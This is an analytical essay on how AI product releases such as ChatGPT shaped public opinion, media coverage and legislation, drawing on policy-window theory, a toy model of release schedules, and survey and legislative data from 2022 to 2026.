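Passing a law takes more than attention. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams: problems that people want solved, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and who is in power. He called an occasional opportunity to join the three a policy window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe these windows as often fleeting. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as saying that advocates who miss one must "bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

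A sudden rise in concern is therefore of little use to people who have no proposal ready. In the November 2023 discussion among AI safety researchers, one participant recalled being unenthusiastic about colleagues who sought positions of power without clear ideas about what to do there. If they had gained influence while concern was high, they would have had nothing to propose.

Kingdon thought that problems often need a focusing event before officials notice them. He counted crises and disasters, symbols that catch on, and a policymaker's personal experience as focusing events. On this definition, a senator's first conversation with a chatbot could be one. Birkland (2018) argues that the definition was too broad, and that later scholars have mostly kept the part about sudden, unpredictable events.

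The usual examples of focusing events are disasters. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, which often tried to widen or contain the issue. Some scholars now apply the term to AI. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (2024), for example, treats generative AI as a focusing event.

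The comparison with disasters is imperfect because a launch reveals an ability rather than a harm. People who have seen a chemical plant explode know what they want the government to prevent, but those who have seen a chatbot write an essay may conclude that AI is dangerous, that their children should learn to use it, or that they should buy shares in the company. A launch can draw as much attention as a disaster, but it leaves interest groups, including the company that made the product, more room to argue about what it means.

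### Cascades and the missing fire alarm

Beliefs can also appear to jump because people were hiding them. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people privately opposed their governments but would protest only if enough others did first.

The same thing could happen in a legislature. Suppose ten members are privately worried about AI. One will speak up regardless of what the others do. Two will speak once two colleagues have, and the other seven need 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 colleagues respectively to speak first. The first member speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else needs at least two others. Now suppose one of the two members who needed two colleagues becomes slightly bolder and needs only one. She speaks, which makes two, so the next member speaks, and so on until all ten have spoken. An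 observer would think the members had suddenly changed their minds, although nine of the ten had not changed their minds about anything.

Publicity can start such a cascade because it lets people see what others know. The political scientist Michael Chwe has argued that this is why public ceremonies and popular television broadcasts matter. Each viewer of the Super Bowl knows that millions of others are watching the same advertisement, which is valuable to a company whose product is more useful when others use it too. A launch that dominates the news could similarly create common knowledge about AI.

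The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that AI would never produce such a moment early enough. He cited a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which eight groups of three students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Five groups neither reacted nor reported it, even when they began to cough. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Each person was trying to look calm while checking whether the others were worried.

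Yudkowsky pointed out that smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm is. People leave when the alarm rings because they know that everyone else has heard it and that nobody will think them foolish. He expected advances in AI to be like smoke, since a sceptic could always say that the latest feat was easier than it looked. Leading researchers had written that they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when AI seemed impressively smart in conversation. He thought these signs would come too late. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the institute that published his essay, quoted his warning that people who fail to act without an alarm will not do so "until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

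He also gave historical reasons for doubting that people would recognise the signs. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to an invention can be so wrong, the public is unlikely to do better.

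ChatGPT was a problem for this argument. A reader later commented under the essay that ChatGPT did seem smart in conversation, and asked whether that made it an AGI already. In the November 2023 discussion, one participant concluded that the essay's basic idea had proved false, because some developments had alarmed a good number of people and changed the political landscape. They resolved to trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric less when no clearly stated model supported it.

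They were partly right, because Yudkowsky underestimated how quickly it could become respectable to worry about AI in public. ChatGPT worked much as he said an alarm does. Specialists learnt little from it that they could not have learnt from the model already available to developers, but everyone knew that everyone else had seen it. But it did not create agreement that AGI was imminent, and his more specific claim was that such agreement would never come before the end. Researchers went on disagreeing about how far away AGI was, and sceptics could still find reasons to discount each new result.

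A commenter on the essay also noted that people respond to fire alarms partly because they did drills as children. Regular releases might serve as drills that teach people what to do when a dangerous system arrives, but they might equally serve as false alarms and teach people not to worry about an impressive new model.

### How long attention lasts

Public attention usually fades before anyone has solved the problem. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the public's sense of crisis mostly reflects a cycle of rising interest and growing boredom, and not changes in real conditions. He was writing about the environment, soon after the first Earth Day, as Gupta (2015) notes. The cycle has five stages:

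1. A problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. The public discovers the problem, often after dramatic events, and is confident that society can solve it quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from many of them.
4. They become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets occasional bursts of interest, and any institutions created at the height of concern remain.

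Institutions created during the early enthusiasm can outlast it. Downs's example was the US Office of Economic Opportunity, which survived after poverty stopped being a central public issue. Peters and Hogwood (1985) later found that governments reorganise most during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. If AI follows the same pattern, a government that spends the first year after a shock commissioning reports may not be ready to legislate until voters have lost interest.

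It isn't clear that AI will follow the issue-attention cycle. In the extract reprinted in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), Downs said that issues that go through the cycle generally hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack lasting excitement. AI has fitted the first two reasonably well so far. But companies keep launching new models, and each may renew the excitement that issues like poverty lose. This is an argument for regular releases if each one is striking enough to be noticed. A series of small improvements might never get the public beyond the cycle's first stage.

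### A simple model of release schedules

A small model helps to separate the effects of releasing often, releasing late and making a product easier to use. It is purely illustrative and all its numbers are invented. The best existing system improves by one point a month. People keep their old belief until the best public system exceeds it by at least 6 points, and then they adopt the correct figure for that public system. If P(t) is the capability of the best public system in month *t* and B(t) is what people believe, then

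B(t) = P(t) if P(t) − B(t−1) ≥ 6, and otherwise B(t) = B(t−1).

The perception overhang includes unreleased capability, so it can be larger than P(t) − B(t). The table gives results after each schedule has settled into its pattern, with the gap averaged over the months from one jump to the next.

| Release schedule | Size of each jump | Gap just after a jump | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month, without delay | 6 | 0 | 2.5 |
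| Once a year | 12 | 0 | 5.5 |
| One release after two years of withholding | 24 | 0 | 11.5 |
| Every month, but six months late | 6 | 6 | 8.5 |

Frequent release makes the jumps smaller but can't eliminate them. If a company releases a model every *r* months, the size of the jump in months is the smallest multiple of *r* that is at least 6. A company that releases every four months causes jumps of 8 months, because the first release is too small for people to notice and the second surprises them. Releasing every three months gives jumps of 6 months, and so does releasing every month, because people ignore the extra releases. Beyond a certain point, releasing more often doesn't make the jumps any smaller.

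If a company always releases its models six months late, people's beliefs still change in steps of 6 points, but they remain 6 points behind after each step. Their average error is larger than under yearly releases, even though the jumps are half the size. Someone who fears panicky legislation should therefore prefer the six-month delay, while someone who fears that governments will do too little should prefer yearly releases. Altman worried about the first danger and Ord about the second, so they could disagree about a release schedule while accepting the same model of how beliefs change.

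Making a product easier to use lowers the threshold, because people notice smaller improvements when they can see them for themselves. With a threshold of 2 points, monthly release would give jumps of only 2 points. But lowering the threshold can itself cause a jump. Suppose developers have access to a model through an API and the public's beliefs are 5 points behind it, just short of the threshold for noticing. If the company puts the same model into a free app and the threshold falls to 2, beliefs jump by 5 points at once, although the technology has not improved. Something like this may have happened with ChatGPT.

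A jump in one person's beliefs need not cause a jump in public opinion. Imagine six people who each update in steps of six points but who last updated in different months. With monthly releases, one of them updates each month, and the average belief rises smoothly by one point a month. With a yearly release, all six update on the same day. Frequent releases can therefore spread the correction across the population as well as over time, unless a cascade makes everyone react at once.

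People in the model learn only from systems they can use, not from announcements. This favours release, because a company that could change people's beliefs by publishing test results or giving a demonstration could withhold an AI model for two years without causing a jump of 24. The model also treats capability as a single number and assumes that releases don't speed up research, although Scott Alexander's main worry about OpenAI's strategy was that they would.

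Overreaction is missing too. If people overestimated a 12-point jump by half, they would think AI was 6 points better than it was and would keep overestimating it for the next six months. Laws passed during those months would regulate systems that did not yet exist. That might be a mistake, or it might help, since the law might otherwise never be ahead of the technology.

Forgetting would strengthen the case for frequent release. If beliefs drifted down by half a point a month when nothing reminded people of what AI can do, the gap between belief and the public system would grow by 1.5 points a month under monthly release. People would still make jumps of 6 points, but every four months. Under yearly release, each jump would grow from 12 points to 18. But Downs described people losing interest in a problem, and someone who is bored with AI may still remember what it can do.

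## What did ChatGPT change in public opinion and politics?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, journalists were writing several times as much about AI, legislators were mentioning it far more often, and people in several countries had become more worried about it. Researchers have measured these changes fairly well. The argument for release depends on whether people also gained a better idea of what AI could do, and researchers know much less about that.

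### More attention

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) has the widest count of political attention to AI. Mentions of AI in the legislative records of 80 countries rose 74%, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. The United Kingdom had the most in 2023 (405), followed by the United States (240) and Australia (227).

Legislators had already been talking more about AI for years. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), mentions grew nearly 6.5 times between 2016 and 2022, or about 37% a year on average. If that growth had continued, there would have been about 1,700 mentions in 2023, so only about half of that year's increase goes beyond the earlier trend. This estimate is crude, because the two reports covered slightly different countries and the growth may not have been steady, but it measures the shock more fairly than the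 whole increase does.

The talk led to many proposals and few laws:

| Stanford HAI's count | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bills on AI proposed in the US Congress | 88 | 181 |
| Bills on AI proposed in US states | 61 | 150 |
| US federal regulations that mention AI | 16 | 25 |
| Laws mentioning AI passed in 128 countries | 39 | 28 |

Congress passed one of its 181 AI-related bills, and only four of the 25 AI-related federal regulations were mainly about AI. The number of AI laws passed worldwide fell. Altman feared that a sudden shock would push governments into rushed decisions, but most legislatures did not decide anything in the first year after ChatGPT's release.

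Legislators in different countries also talked about different things. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined automated text analysis with close reading of speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the EU Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, mostly because members were concerned about ethics and regulation. But members of Congress emphasised defence, Singapore's members emphasised economic innovation and the workforce, and members of the EU Parliament emphasised ethical governance. Swiss members said relatively little, mostly about regulation. All four had access to much the same product, so the differences must come from what each already cared about.

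The political scientists Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found less change in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024. They studied the documents' narratives, meaning who appears as a hero or beneficiary and what is presented as the solution. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German institute where Goldmann works, reports that these narratives stayed largely the same. Before and after ChatGPT's release, the documents expressed confidence in AI's potential, treated AI as something governments can control and called for coordinated regulation.

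The two findings are compatible, because people can talk about AI more often without changing what they say about it. The Parliament had been working on the AI Act since 2021 and already had a settled view of AI when ChatGPT was released. Formal documents may also change more slowly than speeches. Either way, a surge in mentions is poor evidence that politicians have changed their minds.

Journalists reacted more strongly than legislators did. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch, using 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in the United States, Britain and India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract calls the rise tenfold. Coverage roughly tripled at BuzzFeed.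 At Fox News, only about 1% of the sampled articles predated the launch.

The articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be smaller, but it is far too large for search bias alone to explain. At most of the sites, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. The rest covered AI, which ChatGPT had made newsworthy, without naming the product.

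### More worry

The coverage also focused more on danger. Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk, and found that the share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people then read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Many of the new worries were specific, such as email fraud and cheating in exams, but vague references to the threat of AI also roughly doubled.

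Most of the increase in articles with danger-related language came from the increase in AI coverage overall. On these figures, the 18 sites published about 50 such articles a month before the launch and about 377 after it. If the share of AI articles with such language had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 a month. A regular reader would have seen many more warnings about AI even if journalists had been no more likely to give them.

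Polls also found the public more worried. Pew regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. That share was 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *2024 AI Index Report* (2024). The report also cites an international survey in which 52% of people said AI products and services made them nervous, 13 percentage points more than in 2022.

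The most detailed study of opinion is Swiss. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, put the same questions to 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and to 1,488 in July and August 2023. They weighted both samples to match the adult population by age, gender, language region, education and political orientation. Respondents considered seven decisions that an AI system might make:

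- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing whom to interview for a job
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner.

For each decision, people said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make it, and how much say humans should have. The table shows averages across all seven decisions.

| Answer | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
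|---|---|---|
| AI decision "not acceptable at all" | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| AI decision "definitely acceptable" | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Humans and AI should decide together | 72.1% | 66.7% |
| AI should decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Acceptance fell in most of the seven cases, though the paper gives the number of significant falls as five in one place and four in another. The small drop in support for AI deciding alone could be due to chance. Outright opposition grew but remained a minority view, since most people still wanted humans and AI to share the decision.

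None of these questions was about chatbots. The questionnaire described AI as software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions, such as Siri, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and told people to ignore the superhuman machines of science fiction. The Swiss became less willing to let AI make decisions about loans and prisoners during a boom in products that write text, so their opinion of one kind of AI seems to have affected their opinion of all kinds.

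The change also varied by education and gender. People with university degrees kept roughly the same views, while those with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven cases, while men's fell significantly only for loans. Baumann and colleagues describe the overall change as an association with the boom because they had no comparable group that was unaffected by it.

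Early users of these tools were more cheerful. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 3 million English-language posts on generative AI from January 2019 to 26 March 2023 and found the mood generally positive. Illustrators were an exception, mainly because they objected to how companies had used artists' work to build the systems. Posts in which people were just playing with ChatGPT tended to be happy. People who post about a new technology are not typical of the public, so this doesn't contradict the polls, but it does suggest that trying ChatGPT was not in itself what frightened people.

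### Better knowledge?

None of these surveys included a question about what AI could do. The second Swiss survey came closest, with a question about ChatGPT. By mid-2023, 96% of respondents had heard of it, 45% had tried it and 15% used it regularly. These figures don't show how well people understood it.

Acceptance of AI could have fallen because people learnt about its flaws by using it. A user who has watched ChatGPT invent a source has good reason to oppose using AI for medical diagnosis. But someone who has never used ChatGPT and has only read warnings might give the same answer. Comparing users with non-users would help a little to tell these explanations apart, though people who distrust AI may be less likely to try it.

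Pew's surveys suggest that worry about AI grew among people who followed the subject as well as among those who didn't. Among Americans who said they had heard a lot about AI, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in December 2022 to 47% in August 2023. But this question measured how much people said they had heard, not what they knew.

There is better evidence that experts changed their beliefs. The research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In mid-2022, 738 researchers together gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers together gave a 50% chance by 2047. The date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after moving by only about a year between the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys.

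The researchers also forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, and this date moved from 2164 to 2116. Oddly, they expected machines to be able to do every task 69 years before they could do every job. The forecasts depend so heavily on the wording that the exact dates mean little. The change between the surveys is more informative because the wording stayed the same, although the second survey drew on researchers from six publication venues instead of two.

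These were forecasts, not estimates of current ability, but researchers probably would not have brought them forward so far unless recent systems had surprised them. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) also notes that the technical advances surprised even some experts. Specialists could have followed progress month by month, yet they too seem to have changed their views abruptly. If so, continuous access to information may not be enough to make people's beliefs change gradually.

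Researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner, but they did not think it more dangerous. In both surveys, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Pew found that the public had become more worried, but nobody knows whether it had also become better at judging what AI could do.

### The political acts of 2023

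Politicians made many decisions on AI in 2023, but they had been preparing some of them long before ChatGPT. The table lists the main decisions from that year.

| Date in 2023 | What happened | What existed before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Italy's data protection authority blocks ChatGPT | General privacy law, but no plan to restrict chatbots |
| 16 May | A US Senate subcommittee questions Altman about regulating AI | Congressional hearings on AI since at least 2016 |
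| 14 June | The European Parliament adds rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, to its version of the AI Act | A European Commission proposal from April 2021, and draft rules on general-purpose AI from 2022 |
| 21 July | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House | No direct forerunner |
| 15 August | China's rules on generative AI take effect | Rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media, which regulators had finished days before the launch |
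| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | A "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" from October 2022, and a risk framework that Congress had already ordered |
| 1–2 November | 28 countries endorse the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and Britain announces its AI Safety Institute | A 2021 national strategy that mentioned long-term risks, but no plan for a summit |
| 9 December | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | The 2021 proposal and several years of work by expert groups |

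Italy acted fastest. Its regulator blocked ChatGPT, objecting that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. It lifted the block after about four weeks, once OpenAI had given people more information and ways to object to the use of their data. These concerns had little to do with what ChatGPT could do, and a much weaker chatbot with as many users could have raised them too.

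The Senate hearing is a better example of politicians responding to capability. Altman proposed a government agency that would license the most powerful models, and several senators were receptive, but Congress did not create the agency. Biden's executive order went further than any earlier American measure because it required companies that trained the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. But he relied on existing powers, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, and a later president could cancel the order without Congress.

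The European Union's rules for general-purpose models are the hardest case to judge. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by what they were for, which doesn't work well for a model that people can use for almost anything. National governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT. France circulated draft rules on general-purpose AI in May 2022, and ministers from the member states adopted a joint position that covered such models on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch and too soon for it to have had much influence on the text.

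The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act was much more demanding, and the final agreement placed extra duties on the most powerful models. Strict rules were not inevitable, since France, Germany and Italy tried in November 2023 to replace binding rules for these models with self-regulation. ChatGPT probably made the rules stricter than they would otherwise have been, although general-purpose models were already on the European agenda before its release.

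Britain changed course more clearly than the EU did. In a white paper of March 2023, the government rejected new AI legislation in favour of guidance from existing regulators, and emphasised innovation. In November it hosted a summit on catastrophic risk. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) argues that the government changed its approach because it perceived a crisis and came to see AI as a threat to humanity. The study interprets policy and can't show what would have happened without the crisis. But the sequence fits Cheung's account, and Britain had no half-finished AI bill that could explain the change.

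Most of the measures without a forerunner were temporary, voluntary or declarations of intent. The AI Act, which is binding and detailed, took years of preparation. This roughly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which people can use a sudden opportunity only if they have a proposal ready. China is a partial exception. Its regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and binding rules took effect four months later, though the regulators could build on their recent work on deepfakes. They moved faster than the other lawmakers but still had time to reconsider, and Stanford HAI notes that the final version was milder than the draft. For example, the draft told companies to ensure that their training data was accurate, while the final version asked them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy.

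### How much of this was due to ChatGPT?

Four other events could have caused some of these changes. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 1 May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about its dangers. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

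The Swiss study can't separate the effects of these events from those of ChatGPT, because they all happened between its two surveys. They also all fall within Ryazanov and colleagues' second period, which ends on 31 May. Warnings made up three times as large a share of the labelled situations in that period as in the first. One would expect a rise in months that included open letters and a famous resignation, but comparing two half-years can't show when the rise began.

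Pew's timing is more helpful because its 2022 poll ran from 12 to 18 December, about two weeks after the launch. Concern stood at 38% and had barely moved since the previous year. The launch therefore did not cause an immediate wave of public alarm, and nearly all of the rise came later. ChatGPT may have taken several months to reach most people or to worry them, or GPT-4 and the warnings may have caused much of the rise.

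Miyazaki and colleagues' counts allow a rough comparison of the interest in each product. Dividing their totals by the number of days covered gives these averages:

| Product | Period | Posts counted | Posts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 to 26 March 2023 | 237,190 | about 230 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 to 26 March 2023 | 1,751,065 | about 15,000 |
| GPT-4 | 14 to 26 March 2023 | 245,174 | about 19,000 |

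GPT-4 averaged more Twitter posts a day than ChatGPT, but its average covers only the first 13 days, when interest in a launch is usually greatest. Some posts will also have mentioned both products. ChatGPT attracted more than 60 times as many posts a day as GPT-3, and GPT-4 then launched to an audience that was already paying attention. So ChatGPT began the surge on Twitter, and GPT-4 at least helped to sustain it.

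The stated reasons for a political decision sometimes indicate what caused it. The Italian order named ChatGPT and came shortly after a leak of its users' data, so it would probably have happened without GPT-4 or Hinton. The Bletchley summit seems more likely to have been a response to the warnings. The British government expressed little alarm in its white paper, published four months after ChatGPT's launch, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement on extinction. White papers take months to write, so ministers may have changed their minds more slowly than these dates suggest.

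The warnings alone would probably not have been enough. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on AI safety in 2015, signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among others, but no government responded with a summit. By 2023, politicians could try a system that made the warnings easier to believe. Most plausibly, ChatGPT drew attention to AI, and the people giving warnings directed part of that attention towards catastrophic risk. If so, a release teaches people about danger only when someone credible explains what it means.

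### What lasted and what governments reversed

Political attention to AI kept growing in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that mentions of AI in legislatures rose by another 21%, from 1,557 to 1,889. The previous year's report gave a figure of 2,175 for 2023, but Stanford HAI then began to count several mentions in one session as one, so comparing 2,175 with 1,889 would wrongly suggest that interest fell.

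US states enacted 131 laws on AI in 2024, up from 49 the year before, and the number of federal regulations that mention AI rose from 25 to 59. Many of the state laws dealt with narrow problems such as deepfakes in election campaigns, on which at least a dozen states passed laws that year. Most of the legislative response therefore came a year or more after ChatGPT's release. The delay gave lawmakers time to think, but the technology had improved by the time they wrote the rules.

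The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, and in May the Commission set up an AI Office with more than 140 staff to help enforce it. Japan, France, Germany and several other countries agreed at a summit in Seoul to create their own AI safety institutes.

Other measures did not last. In March 2024 India told technology companies to get government approval before launching new AI models, but it dropped the requirement within a month, after entrepreneurs and investors objected. This shows that hasty rules can be easy to undo. In August, Britain's new Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion of promised spending on computing, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It said the previous government had never properly funded the plans, so the decision may have had more to do with the budget than with AI.

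In September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required companies to test frontier models for safety before releasing them. He thought its standards were excessive. The veto was a more serious setback for those who had hoped the shock would lead to strict rules, because most of the leading companies are based in California.

The largest American reversal came on 20 January 2025, when President Trump kept a campaign promise by revoking Biden's executive order on his first day in office. The following month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

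Governments were still interested in AI, but many now saw it mainly as an industry to build. Stanford HAI lists commitments of €109 billion for AI infrastructure in France, $47.5 billion for semiconductors in China and $100 billion for a Saudi programme. Downs expected the public to become bored with a problem once it saw the cost of solving it. In this case, by contrast, politicians kept talking about AI while their priorities shifted from its risks to its economic value. US federal documents had also treated AI mostly as a matter of growth and competition before ChatGPT, so the US shift was partly a return to an older view.

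In Europe the reversal was slower. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify the AI Act and postpone some of it. By early 2026, according to the European law website Jean-Monnet-Saar, the carefully prepared groundwork for the act had stalled. A Council of the EU note of 17 June 2026 reports the outcome of the Parliament's first reading of the package. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package became law in July and delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

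These high-risk rules were the core of the original 2021 proposal. The duties for general-purpose models, which ChatGPT had influenced much more, had already begun to apply in August 2025. The delay therefore affected the older part of the law and was not simply a result of Europe recovering from the shock of 2023.

Downs also expected some institutions to outlast the enthusiasm that created them, as the British institute has. It has survived a change of government and a change of name, and in 2026 it was testing frontier models that the public could not use, such as Claude Mythos Preview. Britain probably would not have founded it so soon without the reaction to ChatGPT. British ministers can now learn what a new model does without waiting for a company to release it.

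## Did release cause the shock of 2023, or did earlier withholding?

OpenAI opened an API for GPT-3 in June 2020, more than two years before it launched ChatGPT. At first, only developers admitted from a waiting list could use it. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, after which people in most countries could sign up, pay for what they used and try the model on a web page called the Playground. GPT-3 had been released, but most people never tried it. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported from company documents that OpenAI expected to earn just under $30 million in 2022, an indication of how small its audience was.

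The technology behind ChatGPT wasn't new either. Altman estimated that developers had had the model for about ten months, which would date it to January 2022, when OpenAI published its work on InstructGPT. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text, so someone who typed a question might get back several more questions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained the model to produce the kind of answer they preferred. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

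### A small technical step

ChatGPT applied much the same method to conversation. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, OpenAI staff told Heaven they had thought of it as a "research preview" of two-year-old technology. It scored about the same as its predecessors on standard benchmarks. Liam Fedus, an OpenAI scientist, said they hadn't wanted to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance".

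The larger changes were in how people used ChatGPT. They could ask a follow-up question or tell the model to fix a mistake, without learning how to word a prompt. It was free and required no knowledge of programming. Conversations were also easy to share, because people could understand a screenshot without any explanation. John Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT, remembered his Twitter feed filling with these screenshots in the days after the launch.

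Kahn compared the launch to that of Netscape Navigator. Web browsers existed from 1990, but most people discovered the internet only after Netscape came out in 1994. The public came late because the early browsers were awkward to use, not because anyone was withholding the web. Something similar may be true of language models before 2022.

OpenAI did not expect the reaction to ChatGPT. According to Kahn, a team began building the chatbot in early 2022, partly because conversations would provide feedback for training. Beta testers were lukewarm and didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to make expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data, and released ChatGPT almost as a last resort. Greg Brockman, the company's president, admitted that he hadn't known whether it would work. "None of us were that enamored by it," he told Forbes in an interview that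 Willison quotes.

Tech Monitor reported that Altman had expected ChatGPT to get about a tenth of the hype and users it did. *Neuron Makers*, a less reliable secondary account, mentions an internal forecast of a few tens of thousands of users in the first week. ChatGPT had a million within five days. By one estimate in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), it reached 100 million in two months.

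These people knew what the model could do but misjudged how much it would surprise everyone else. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that staff spent so much time with the models that they forgot how surprising outsiders could find them. This complicates a policy of gradual release, because a company that wants to close the perception overhang in small steps needs to know how big it is.

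Altman couldn't explain the reaction to ChatGPT either. It puzzled him because the step from GPT-3 "should have been predictable", according to a fuller transcript of his January 2023 interview with Connie Loizos, StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023). He did understand why OpenAI's image generator DALL-E had surprised people, since they had expected AI to take over physical labour first and creative work last, if ever.

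If the model was astonishing in itself, it should have astonished the beta testers too. One difference is that they had to think of uses themselves, while people who tried it after the launch had already seen hundreds of examples they could copy. Kahn writes that on the first day alone, users got ChatGPT to debug code, invent a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies and write a *Seinfeld* script. The testers may also have been few, or too used to chatbots to be impressed. But much of the reaction probably came from people showing ChatGPT to one another, which could happen only once many of them had it.

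### Google's LaMDA

Google is a better example of withholding. In May 2021 it announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, and presented dialogues in which LaMDA played the planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. For more than a year only Google staff could talk to it. From August 2022 the company let small groups of outsiders try it in an app limited to a few tasks, such as breaking a goal into a list. Loizos said to Altman that Google had told its employees the technology was too imperfect and could harm the company's reputation.

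Most people who knew of LaMDA had heard of it through Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in June 2022 that it had become sentient. Google suspended and later dismissed him. In January 2023 Loizos admitted she had thought at the time that he "sounded like a crackpot". After seeing ChatGPT, she wondered whether Google's system was amazing too.

This is only one person's reaction, but it shows how a gap can persist despite heavy publicity. Newspapers widely covered LaMDA, a chatbot so fluent that it had convinced a Google engineer it was conscious. People had good reason to reject his claim, but many seem to have dismissed the fluency too, since they couldn't try LaMDA themselves. Loizos then changed her mind about LaMDA after using another company's product. So a release can correct beliefs about models that other companies are still withholding.

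One company's release can also lead another to stop withholding its models. Kahn reported that Google had declared an internal "code red" in response to ChatGPT, and MIT Technology Review reported that it was fast-tracking LaMDA. Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in February 2023 and opened it to people in the United States and Britain in March. Altman had expected Google to do this, and told Loizos he hoped people would remind the company of its worries about imperfection when it launched something anyway.

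### A stored-up gap or a striking launch?

The two explanations differ on what would have happened without ChatGPT. If companies caused the shock by restricting access earlier, something else would eventually have revealed the gap between what AI could do and what the public believed, and it was lucky that ChatGPT did so while the technology was still weak. If the launch itself caused the shock, people would otherwise have changed their minds slowly or not at all. OpenAI's earlier releases had taught the public very little, so the second explanation gives no reason to think more of them would have helped.

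| | If a stored-up gap caused the shock | If the launch caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes their mind? | Mainly people who had no access before | Everyone who sees the launch, including people who already had access |
| What determines how strong the reaction is? | How far beliefs had fallen behind | How many people try the product at once, and how easily they share it |
| What happens at the next launch? | A smaller reaction, because people have caught up | Another large one |

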